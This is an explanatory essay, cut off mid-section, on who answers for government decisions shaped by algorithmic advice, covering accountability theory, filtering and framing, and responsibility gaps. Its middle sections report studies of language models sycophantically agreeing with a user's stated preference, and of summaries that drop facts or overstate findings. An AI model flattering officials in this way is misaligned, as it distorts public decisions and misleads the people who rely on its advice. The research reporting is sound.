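# Who answers for government decisions shaped by algorithmic advice

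## What is algorithmic advice in government, and who is supposed to answer for a decision?

Algorithmic advice in government consists of the scores, search results, summaries and drafts that software produces for a public official who then makes a decision. The official may be a caseworker ruling on an asylum claim, a social worker choosing which reports of child neglect to investigate, or a minister dividing a budget. An *advisory algorithm* is software whose output informs a decision that a human formally makes. An *automated decision* is one an authority makes with no meaningful human involvement, such as when a tax office's computer issues a penalty for a late return without anyone looking at the case first.

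Democratic government assumes that an identifiable person made a decision and can explain it to a parliament, a court or the public. Automated decisions clearly don't fit that assumption. When an algorithm only advises, an official still signs the decision, so the assumption formally holds, but it is hard to know how much of the decision that official could explain.

The line between advice and automation is sometimes blurry. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) mentions the public-benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, which hold the eligibility rules in code. Caseworkers often reviewed a sample of the outputs before the results became final. Presumably, they decided the sampled claims with the software's help, and the same program decided the rest almost automatically.

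### The main kinds of system

Scoring systems reduce a record to a number. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives families a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that attaches a weight to each recorded fact and combines the weights into a probability. The weights come from past child welfare records, and an auditor can read the weights to see which facts raise a score.

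Search systems find documents. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool called Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarizes the ministry's own notes on conditions in the countries that asylum seekers come from. Officials type a question into a chat window, but must still open the full note before relying on it. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with the tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case.

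Generative systems write new text. Another Home Office tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, uses a large language model (a program that composes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. During the 2024 pilot, specialists checked every summary before officials used it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question, Home Office minister Alex Norris described the tool as "an aid to case working" that had become operational that April, and added that officials must still read all the evidence. By October, the campaign group Open Rights Group was reporting in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the ministry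 used both tools in every asylum decision without telling claimants, and that the ministry's experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The same technology can draft a refusal letter or a list of policy options if given a different instruction.

Agents act over several steps, using the result of each to choose the next. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a chatbot with hand-written rules, and the country is now adding a language model that can query public databases to handle complicated requests. Bürokratt serves citizens and does not yet advise officials, but software built the same way could gather and arrange an official's file.

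These kinds overlap (the asylum search tool also writes summaries), and "advisory" describes only a system's role. Rystrøm and colleagues object to sorting systems by role because one that "suggests" might produce a single number or several paragraphs. They sort by construction instead, from hand-coded rules, through learned models that experts can or cannot inspect, to general-purpose models and agents. Their objection is a good one when a decision has to be explained. Someone in Allegheny County can open the model and find the weight that raised a score, but nobody can trace a sentence in an asylum summary that way. The model is too complex to inspect, and a *supplier*, the company that builds or provides the system, usually controls the training of general-purpose models. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute, since it need not match whatever produced the output. With agents,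 there may be no single moment of decision to explain.

Some researchers also confuse different kinds of system. Rystrøm and colleagues found that, of 91 prominent papers on AI in government, 31% used one kind of system to motivate their work but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, meaning a body such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or the public. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars use the word more broadly, to include inexpensive and courteous public service, but Bovens's narrower definition lets an observer check whether the relation exists.

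On this definition, a ministry that publishes its data is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum has to examine what it publishes. Public consultation does not count as accountability either, because it gathers views before a decision, whereas an account comes afterwards. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences, and some would settle for reporting and debate. Bovens insisted that it does, since otherwise an official is only volunteering information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish anyone but still get complainants redress.

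*Answerability* is the part of accountability that requires giving a true and adequate explanation when asked. In *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance*, Papadopoulos (2023) places it first of three steps, followed by debate and then by consequences and correction, which he calls enforceability. He notes that one step can be strong while another is weak. A parliament can force out a minister who never managed to explain anything, and an official can give a complete explanation to a committee that does nothing with it. This distinction matters for algorithmic advice because installing a summarising tool takes away nobody's power to discipline the official who signs a decision, but may take away part of that official's ability to explain it.

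In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) distinguished moral responsibility, which is contributing to an outcome, from accountability, which is having to answer for it or suffer sanctions. He thought accountability should follow responsibility, but it often does not. For example, a minister may have to answer for a refusal she had never heard of, while the person who caused it answers to no one outside the office.

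Legal liability, the duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, can fall on an authority as a whole without any finding about which employee was at fault. According to Bovens, most European countries accept civil and administrative claims against the state but exempt it from criminal liability. Thompson (2004) observed in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger share of damages.

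### The chain from voter to official

Kaare Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000) analyses parliamentary democracies using agency theory, the study of what happens when one party (the principal) hands a power to another (the agent). Voters delegate to members of parliament, who delegate most of their authority to a cabinet of ministers, who delegate in turn to civil servants and public bodies. Civil servants answer to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at election time, forming the *accountability chain*. As Bovens points out, everyone in the middle of the chain is both actor and forum, while voters only receive accounts and the lowest officials only give them. An advisory algorithm sits below those officials, where the chain has no further link.

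Strøm was not especially confident in the chain even when it included only people. He thought parliamentary government was good at keeping the wrong people out of office, but less reliable at controlling what office-holders do once nobody is watching. He listed ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among its drawbacks. Software that makes past decisions harder to explain therefore adds to a weakness that parliamentary government already has.

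Presidential systems have more than one line of accountability. American voters elect the president and Congress separately. The head of a federal department answers to the president, who can dismiss her, and to congressional committees, which can summon her and cut her budget. Each can catch problems the other misses, but they may want incompatible things from her.

Courts and auditors are outside the chain of delegation. A court has delegated nothing to the licensing authority whose decision it reviews. It acts when an affected person complains, and it tests the decision against legal standards. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind for this reason. Audit offices and ombudsmen examine spending, efficiency or fair treatment, often across many cases. They can usually expose a fault but not compel a remedy, so they depend on parliament to press the minister, who then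 presses the agency.

### The problem of many hands

All of these forums need someone to question, and that person is hard to find in a large organisation. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the *problem of many hands*. He argued that so many human officials contribute, in so many ways, to what a modern state does that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for the result to any one of them. Bovens explains that this happens as a decision passes through a series of desks and committees. Newcomers follow the rules they inherited and add some of their own, then move on before anyone discovers that the rules work badly. Several people end up sharing responsibility, and each can point to the others.

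Thompson rejected the two usual answers to the question of who is responsible. The first holds the person at the top responsible for everything, but a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it, and the search for whoever made the mistake often stops there. The second holds the whole organisation responsible, which leaves its members either all equally to blame or all excused. He proposed pursuing individual responsibility much further than investigators usually try to, using two ordinary tests: whether the person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether the person acted without ignorance or compulsion.

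Officials have a stock of excuses to set against these tests, and Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, worked through them:

- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In an office this is often true. But if it excuses one official it excuses each possible replacement in turn, until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient to bring about the result.
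- "I didn't know." Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive need not have foreseen the particular error. It is enough that she should have known errors of that kind were probable.
- "I had no choice." This usually means that the official did not choose the range of options. The official remains responsible for picking among them, and whoever assigns blame has to specify which alternatives were realistically open.

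Thompson cites the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of a failure to ask such questions. Its members decided against blaming individuals, and their 567-page report used phrases such as "information was not shared", which did not identify who should have shared it. Thompson also conceded that even after investigators have given every individual a fair share of the blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm.

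In *The Responsibility of Advisers* (2004), Thompson described a common assumption that the official who makes a decision takes the blame for it and the adviser takes none, unless the adviser deceived the official or made a mistake the official could not have been expected to allow for. He thought this assumption too generous to advisers. Philosophers disagree about whether replacing the human adviser with software creates a worse problem, a *responsibility gap* in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harmful outcome.

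### One refusal, from file to minister

Suppose a woman applies to a national authority for a licence to run a small care home. Her file, the *source material*, is 140 pages long. It includes an inspector's report listing three safety breaches at a home she used to manage, and a letter the same inspector wrote five months later, confirming that she had fixed all three. The inspector can explain both documents but has no part in the decision.

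The authority runs the file through a summarising tool, which produces a page that lists the breaches but omits the letter. Showing the decision-maker only part of the information is called *filtering*. The page also sets out two options, with refusal first and already ticked. This is *framing*, which covers the choice of options, their order, their wording and the default. The supplier can explain how it tested the tool and how often summaries contain errors, but probably not why this summary left out the letter. The authority's managers can explain why they bought the tool and what they told staff about checking it.

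An official with thirty files to clear reads the page, finds the breaches in the inspection report and signs a refusal citing "unresolved safety failings". She is the *nominal decision-maker*, the person who holds the legal power and signs, whether or not she made the choice. She can honestly explain how she got from the breaches to the refusal, but not why the letter counted for nothing, because she does not know it exists. If she trusted the page without adequate checking, psychologists would call that *automation bias*. By Thompson's test, her ignorance excuses her only if she had no reason to expect such omissions. An authority that had rejected one summary in eleven during its own pilot could hardly claim it had no reason to expect them.

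The applicant writes to her member of parliament, who asks the minister why the authority disregarded the letter. The minister can explain the law and the licensing policy, but for everything else she relies on the authority, which relies on the official. The authority tells her that the official considered all the evidence, as the rules require. This is false, though everyone who passed it along may have believed it.

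A court would have the letter and could ask whether the authority met its *duty to inquire*, the legal duty to take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs to make a decision. The court might set the refusal aside without learning how the letter went missing. An auditor who compared a few thousand files with their summaries could find out how often such letters go missing, but not why this one did.

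Suppose instead that a junior clerk had written the page. The official could ask him about the letter. He might have forgotten, or he might lie, but he would owe her an answer, she could judge it, and his next appraisal could suffer.

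## How can a system that decides nothing shape the decision?

The official who refused the care-home licence had the power to grant it, and nobody stopped her from opening the file. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), she had formal authority, which is the right to decide, but lacked real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

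Their model has a superior and a subordinate who look into the same set of possible projects. Each either learns what every project is worth or learns nothing. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. An uninformed superior accepts his proposal, because some projects are very bad and she might pick one by choosing blindly. This is sensible as long as their interests overlap at least a little. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome whenever he is informed and she is not. Suppose she has time to study one file in five, and he has a proposal ready for nine in ten. He then settles 72% of the cases (0.8 × 0.9), although she signs them all.

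Aghion and Tirole expected overload and urgency to increase a subordinate's real authority, and overloaded offices are also the most likely to want summarising software. Unlike a human subordinate, an advisory algorithm has no career to advance. But the superior accepts a proposal because she knows too little to judge it herself, so a slant from the software's training can reach the decision as easily as one from a subordinate's ambition.

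### Leaving things out

The subordinate in this model also chooses which of his findings to pass on, and filtering software makes the same kind of selection. Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 submissions on a draft rule, and 50 of them contain a decisive fact. A filter passes 200 submissions to the official, including 90% of the decisive ones, so she never sees the other five.

She cannot tell from her reading that five decisive submissions are missing. The 200 on her desk would look the same if only 45 decisive ones had ever been sent in. A reader may notice a false statement in a summary because it contradicts something else on the page, but an omission creates no such contradiction. To find the missing five, someone has to go back to the 800 submissions that the filter rejected, which is slow. An auditor who read 100 of those at random would have slightly less than an even chance of finding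 any of the five.

The harm depends on what the missing submissions contain and who sent them. If all 50 decisive submissions make the same point, the official misses only some repetition, but if each contains a different fact, the official never sees five of those facts. The losses may also fall on one group. A filter that keeps all 40 decisive submissions from trade associations but only five of the ten from local residents still scores 90%.

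At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments on proposed rules, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 42.3 million such comments, but only about 71% came through the initial processing in usable form, because some records were unreachable and the software could not read some PDFs. They then tested how well their software matched comments to an agency's replies, using a 2017 proceeding in which the Federal Communications Commission had, unusually, cited individual comments by number. The software recovered 88% of about 1,200 known matches and also found many that the commission had not cited. The researchers think vague citations explain part of the shortfall. They could calculate a miss rate only because they had an independent list of correct matches, which an agency using a similar tool on a new consultation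 would not normally have.

Summaries of public opinion may also represent some people's views less well than others'. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a 2025 study, collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and compared summaries by 18 language models. It then gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. On tariffs, the opinions of people who said they were in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's, which is roughly the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models. On an open question about how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Groups picked at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation.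 The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

A summary can also keep a finding and drop its limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts behind them. They looked for summaries that turned a result about particular participants into a claim about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. One trial found that a diabetes drug, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young patients. The model's summary called the drug effective and safe for young people with the disease. A summary of a pilot scheme could mislead a minister in the same way by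 changing "reduced truancy in three towns" to "reduces truancy".

For articles that also had summaries by medical experts, the odds of an overbroad claim (the chance that one appears divided by the chance that it does not) were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds by a factor of 1.9 over a plain request. Setting the software's randomness to zero cut them by 76%. Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts, so the fault is not inherent in the technology. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the source had made the broader claims, not whether the claims were true.

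A summary can also change the tone of its source. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM summaries of news interviews and product reviews changed the sentiment of the original in 21.86% of cases and gave too much weight to its opening in 5.94%. The study used small, already old models such as GPT-3.5, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

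*From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. A model labelled government initiatives by theme, policy instrument and target group, and on average it shared at least one label with human respondents in 84%, 85% and 95% of cases respectively. But one shared label is a weak test, and a summary could pass it and still omit the letter in the care-home file.

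### Recommending

Omission affects a decision because the official lacks information, but a recommendation can change a decision even when the official understands exactly how the adviser operates. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge. Their numbers apply equally to a minister who approves projects.

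Suppose 30% of proposed projects are sound. The minister cannot tell which, and approves a project only if she thinks the probability that it is sound is 0.5 or above. Without advice she approves nothing. A system that endorsed only the sound projects would get 30% approved. But its designer can do better by endorsing every sound project and some unsound ones too. If the system endorses a share *x* of the unsound projects, the probability that an endorsed project is sound is

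0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*)

This stays at 0.5 or above as long as *x* is no more than 3/7. For 1,000 projects, the results are:

| Advice | Approved | Sound among those approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Endorses only sound projects | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Endorses all sound projects and 3/7 of unsound ones | 600 | 300 | 700 |

The minister knows that 70% of projects are unsound, yet she approves the 60% that the system endorses, and half of those are unsound. Her approvals are reasonable, because each endorsed project has an even chance of being sound. But if approving an unsound project is as bad as rejecting a sound one, she decides no better than she would have with no advice. Her rejections are all correct, because the system endorses every sound project, so an auditor who examined only the rejections would find nothing wrong.

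The model assumes that the system is designed to win approvals, that the minister knows the endorsement rates, and that the designer cannot conceal an unfavourable result. The designer chose 3/7 because it is the highest rate at which the minister will still follow the advice (she is assumed to approve when exactly indifferent). Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuader also knows the starting probability. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a persuader who does not know it, which is probably closer to the position of a supplier selling the same product to several ministries.

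Most suppliers presumably have no such plan, but the result is the same if the system endorses 3/7 of unsound projects by accident. A minister who overrates the system can do even worse. If it endorsed 60% of unsound projects, only 42% of its endorsements would be for sound ones, and a minister who knew this would ignore its endorsements. A minister who thought the system was more selective would approve all 720 projects it endorsed, including 420 unsound ones.

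Language models have a known tendency, called sycophantic agreement, to affirm what a user appears to believe or want, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured it in 106 models using 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. The models could answer only yes or no. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh asked about each in turn so that a model's preference for one of them cancelled out.

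Wording alone made a large difference to how often the models agreed. They agreed 31% of the time when a neutral question named both options and asked if one was better, 48% when it named only one, and 71% when it asked whether the user should "go with" that option. Part of this difference reflects a real change in meaning, since two options can both be good enough but cannot both be better. But that doesn't explain why agreement rose by an average of 24 points when the user stated a preference before asking. It rose in 105 of the 106 models.

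Newer models did not resist the user's wishes consistently. They often agreed less when the user ended with "right?", but other wording could have the opposite effect. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user added "right?" and 14 points more often when the user added "maybe?". These figures come from questions about cat names, so nobody should apply them directly to capital budgets. But if the pattern holds there, a minister who tells the system she is inclined to approve a project makes an endorsement more likely whether or not the project is sound, so she learns less from an endorsement.

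In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models for the cause of this agreement. They found that a user's stated opinion enters the processing early and biases the answer the model then retrieves. Disabling the components responsible substantially reduced the agreement and left factual accuracy largely intact. Developers may therefore be able to remove much of this agreement without making the models less accurate.

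### Choosing the options

An adviser can also shape a decision by choosing the minister's options, without changing the facts presented. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums on public spending in which an official, the agenda setter, makes one proposal. Voters must accept either the proposal or a fallback that the law fixes in advance. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, so he or she proposes the largest budget that a majority will prefer to the fallback.

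Suppose a minister wants to spend 4 million on flood defences and current spending is 0. She dislikes overspending as much as underspending, so 8 million is as bad for her as nothing. If her briefing offers a single take-it-or-leave-it plan costing just under 8 million, she accepts it and spends almost twice what she wanted. If current spending were 2 million, she would refuse anything above 6 million. If it were already 4 million, she would refuse any increase. Control over the proposal therefore gives more power when the status quo is worse for her. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this on Oregon's school budgets, because the amount a district could raise without a vote depended on what it had spent in 1916 and so varied widely between districts.

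A minister, unlike a voter in a referendum, can ask for another plan. The model therefore applies to her only when she has no time to ask or does not know that a reasonable plan at 4 million exists. She may well not know if her information about what is feasible also came from the software.

Government software already restricts options in this way. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes how Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains migrants, removed "release" from the recommendations its risk-assessment tool could give. One study he cites estimated that this halved the number of releases. His other example is a program that US disability examiners must use when they first rule on a claim. The Social Security Administration reconfigured it so that examiners could no longer mistakenly base a decision on one particular rule. That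 change may well have prevented errors, but it altered how examiners applied the regulation without anyone amending the regulation.

A language model can narrow the range of options without anyone removing one. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models 64 versions of a question about the best response to climate change, 50 times each. For eight families of models, they compared the raw version, trained only to predict text, with versions that had gone through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. In the large post-trained models, the odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high as in the raw ones. Mentions of political and social change and of alternative economic systems fell.

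They found a similar pattern in answers about poverty and homelessness. Post-training made universal basic income and retraining more prominent, and made pension reform and reform of landlords' practices less so. Asking models to brainstorm widely before answering helped a little. The results partly reflect the questions, many of which asked for the best solution in one sentence, which left little room for a range. The raw model's mix of answers also isn't a standard of good policy, and some ideas may deserve to drop out. Still, an official who asks for "the best approach" is asking much the same question, and will probably get the same few answers as officials in other departments.

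Switching suppliers may not help. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reviews research in which different companies' models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, probably because the companies use overlapping data and similar methods to train them.

Models also tend to suggest adjusting a rule rather than rejecting it. Spangher and colleagues gave several models proposed federal rules from 558 proceedings, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with the public's comments. Of the claims produced by gpt-5-mini, 85.9% recommended modifying the rule and 5.1% opposed it outright, compared with 43.8% and 30.4% of the public's claims. Only 0.8% of the model's claims argued from personal experience, against 5.8% of the public's. When the model's claims addressed the same point as a real comment, they agreed with government commenters 65% of the time and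 with labour unions 48%. Instructing models to write as a particular kind of stakeholder shifted agreement by only a few points overall.

People who comment on regulations are not a representative sample, and a critic who proposes amendments may be more useful than one who only objects. But an agency that used such a model to predict public reaction might expect a debate about details and instead face demands to drop the rule.

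### Changing what the user writes

Drafting software can change the position a person puts forward. In an experiment described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Among those who relied heavily on a language model, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among those who wrote without one. This figure measures the views expressed in the essays, which may differ from what the writers believed, and the researchers concluded that the essays failed to convey the writers' real opinions. In government, the text itself matters because others will later judge a decision by the reasons recorded in a refusal letter or ministerial submission. An official who lets a model soften her reasons may have to defend a position she never held. She may also come to hold it, though the essays cannot show whether this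 happens.

### Who sets these features

Suppliers make the earliest choices, usually without any particular decision in mind. Parikh tested open models at successive stages of training and found that post-training increased every model's agreement with a user's stated preference. In one model, a single stage raised the effect from 19 points to 42. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up sycophantic agreement even from neutral training examples, depending on which "teacher" model generated them.

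The agency chooses the tool, the length of the summary, the cut-off for the filter and often the standard instructions, which can matter a good deal. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), models wrote policy recommendations from reports, and a prompt written by subject experts consistently scored better on automatic measures than the alternative. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that by the time an official reviews an output, others have already fixed the system's objectives, its data and the trade-offs between competing goals. His main example is an imaginary city, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement's removal of "release" fits his description well.

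The person typing the question also has influence, as in the screening of US humanities grants with ChatGPT. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) compared the mental-health treatments that 29 models recommended with the same models' own ratings of those treatments. The models often recommended treatments they rated as poor first choices for the patient when asked for a specific type of treatment, such as a medication, but rarely did so when asked openly what to do. By the same logic, an official who asks which consultancy to hire may be given a name even if it would be better to hire none.

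Together, these choices can distort a decision even if nobody intends to manipulate it. In the care-home case, the supplier might have trained its model to write short, confident summaries because customers preferred them. The authority might have limited each summary to one page so that officials could get through thirty files. The official might have asked for "any safety problems on record". Each would have had a respectable reason, but the summary would have left out the inspector's second letter, which reported that the problems were over.

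## Does anyone remain responsible when the advice came from a machine?

The supplier, the managers and the official all contributed to the wrong decision in the care-home case, but none intended it. Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for a harm only if the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. A driver whose brakes fail without warning meets neither condition, but one who ignored the brake warning light for a month meets both, because he could have repaired the brakes and had good reason to.

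Society has traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what the machine does, which is fair as long as they can predict its behaviour. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can predict the behaviour of a learning machine, even in principle, so it would be unfair to blame anyone for it. He thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes no one would be responsible.

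This argument fits a machine that acts alone better than one that advises. The care-home official could have granted the licence, so she had complete control over the outcome and lacked only knowledge. Matthias may also have asked for more foresight than responsibility requires. Thompson requires only that a person should have known that errors of the same general kind were probable.

### Four kinds of gap

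Matthias described only one of several problems, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish four:

- A *culpability gap* exists when everyone involved in a harm has a legitimate excuse, as when an automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their own conduct to each other. A doctor who relied on an opaque system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
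- A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, because discretion has moved to technical staff, often in private companies, whose work is harder for the public to examine.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it from doing harm.

An advisory algorithm most directly creates the public accountability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of this gap is a government that uses private AI systems to support its decisions. The algorithm also creates the moral accountability gap, since the care-home official could not explain the missing letter even to a sympathetic colleague. An active responsibility gap arises if the supplier relies on officials to catch errors while the officials assume that the supplier has removed them.

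The culpability gap is smaller for advice than for automation. When a tax office's computer issues a penalty by itself, no official has a chance to notice a mistake beforehand. An official who receives advice usually does, so she has an excuse only if she could not reasonably have checked the advice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that the problem of many hands produced culpability gaps in bureaucracies long before machines could learn. They worry that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

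### Who could have stopped the decision?

Logicians have tried to define exactly when a person could have prevented an outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, describe a procedure as a tree. At each fork one person chooses the next branch, and each branch eventually ends in an outcome. A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point along the way, he or she had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different one, whatever everyone else did. This follows the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. (The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whom they cite for the principle, stated it in 1969 in order to argue against it.)

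Under this definition, *diffusion of responsibility* occurs when at least two people are responsible for the same outcome, whereas a gap occurs when no single person is.

Suppose an official can propose closing a rural clinic, and the clinic closes only if the minister then approves. There are three possible results:

| What happens | Who could have guaranteed the opposite? | Result |
|---|---|---|
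| The official proposes closure and the minister approves | Both | Diffusion |
| The official proposes closure and the minister refuses | The minister | One responsible person |
| The official makes no proposal | Nobody | Gap |

If the official proposes closing the clinic and the minister signs, each can point to the other's part in the decision. If the official never proposes closure, the minister never gets to decide, and the official could not have guaranteed closure because the minister might have refused. So if the clinic was dangerous and should have closed, nobody is responsible for keeping it open.

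Naumov and Tao proved that when people act in turn and can see all earlier moves, a procedure avoids diffusion of responsibility only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that whichever path the decision takes, someone at some point has the power to secure any possible outcome alone. If only two people take part, one of them must have this power from the start. But an elected dictatorship can still have diffusion. The US Congress can kill any bill or pass it over the president's veto, but if it fails to override a veto, Congress and the president are both responsible for the bill's failure.

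A second paper, Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), proves a similar result for gaps. A yes-or-no procedure in which everyone has full information is free of gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The clinic procedure fails this test because the official can block closure but cannot bring it about. Letting the minister close the clinic with or without a proposal would remove both the gap and the diffusion, but the official's proposal would then be only advice. That arrangement resembles the constitutional doctrine that the minister answers for everything. The result does not hold when there is a third option, such as reducing the clinic's hours, and most ministerial briefings offer more than two options.

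The definition also excuses people whom most of us would blame. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes US states in which a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board refuses and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent, the definition holds nobody responsible, because neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed clemency alone. Thompson's test would hold the board responsible, because its refusal was enough to cause the execution. A formal gap therefore proves only that no single party could have been certain of preventing the outcome, not that everyone is blameless.

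Jiang and Naumov show that having people act one after another, instead of all at once, can remove a gap but may introduce diffusion. They also prove that checking a procedure for diffusion is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast on large cases. (Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, but checking that a procedure has neither is, surprisingly, only Π₂-complete.) This hardly matters in a small office, since five people with one yes-or-no choice each have only 32 possible combinations of choices, which a clerk could check in an afternoon.

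### Adding the missing fact

So far the official and the minister have known everything relevant. Now suppose closing the clinic is a mistake only because the one bridge to the nearest hospital is about to shut for two years. A resident mentioned the bridge in a consultation response, but the ministry's filtering software rejected the response, and neither the official nor the minister could see rejected responses. The official proposes closure and the minister approves.

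Both could have stopped the closure, so both are still responsible under the first definition. But neither knew that stopping it would avoid a mistake. For such cases, Naumov and Tao also require that the person knew which strategy would work. In their example, Alice holds a long straw and a short one so that they look the same, and Bob draws. He could have drawn the other straw, but it would be unreasonable to blame him for not doing so. Under this stricter test, nobody is responsible for wrongly closing the clinic, so diffusion has become a gap even though everyone's powers are unchanged.

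Suppose instead that the minister could have called up the rejected responses. Reading them and deciding accordingly would then have been a strategy she knew would work, so she would be responsible for the mistake. The same reasoning applies to the care-home official, who had the whole file. But reading 140 pages may not have been a real option for someone with thirty files to clear. The logic cannot be used to settle this, because it takes the list of available actions as given. Managers can therefore create or close a responsibility gap by changing how much time and access they allow.

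A rule that a human must make the final decision does not solve this problem, because it gives the official power but not knowledge. Naumov and Tao proved that a procedure has no gaps of this kind if, on every path, someone at some point knows how to secure either outcome. Some procedures without gaps don't meet this condition. They also proved that every gap-free procedure must have someone on every path who knows how to secure one outcome and has the power to secure the other, even without knowing how, but a procedure that meets this requirement can still have gaps.

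A manager who denied the minister access to the rejected responses may be responsible in a different way. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call a person second-order responsible if he or she could have guaranteed that there would be no gap. For example, if nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference because the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible. By giving the minister access, the manager could have ensured that someone would be responsible for any wrongful closure. (This extends the theory slightly, since Jiang and Naumov assume that everyone knows all earlier moves.)

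They proved that if *n* people each act once, in order, someone is always responsible at the *n*th level or lower. The usual alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome together, but its members can then blame each other. Higher-order responsibility identifies individuals, though at the third or fourth level that person may be a procurement officer who left years ago and never heard of the clinic.

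### Does responsibility return to whoever chose the system?

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides philosophers into fatalists such as Matthias, who think nothing can close the responsibility gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it. A common reason for doubting that gaps exist is that people chose to use the machine. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) illustrate this reasoning with drunk driving in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when it crashes, but we still hold him responsible because he had control when he decided to drink.

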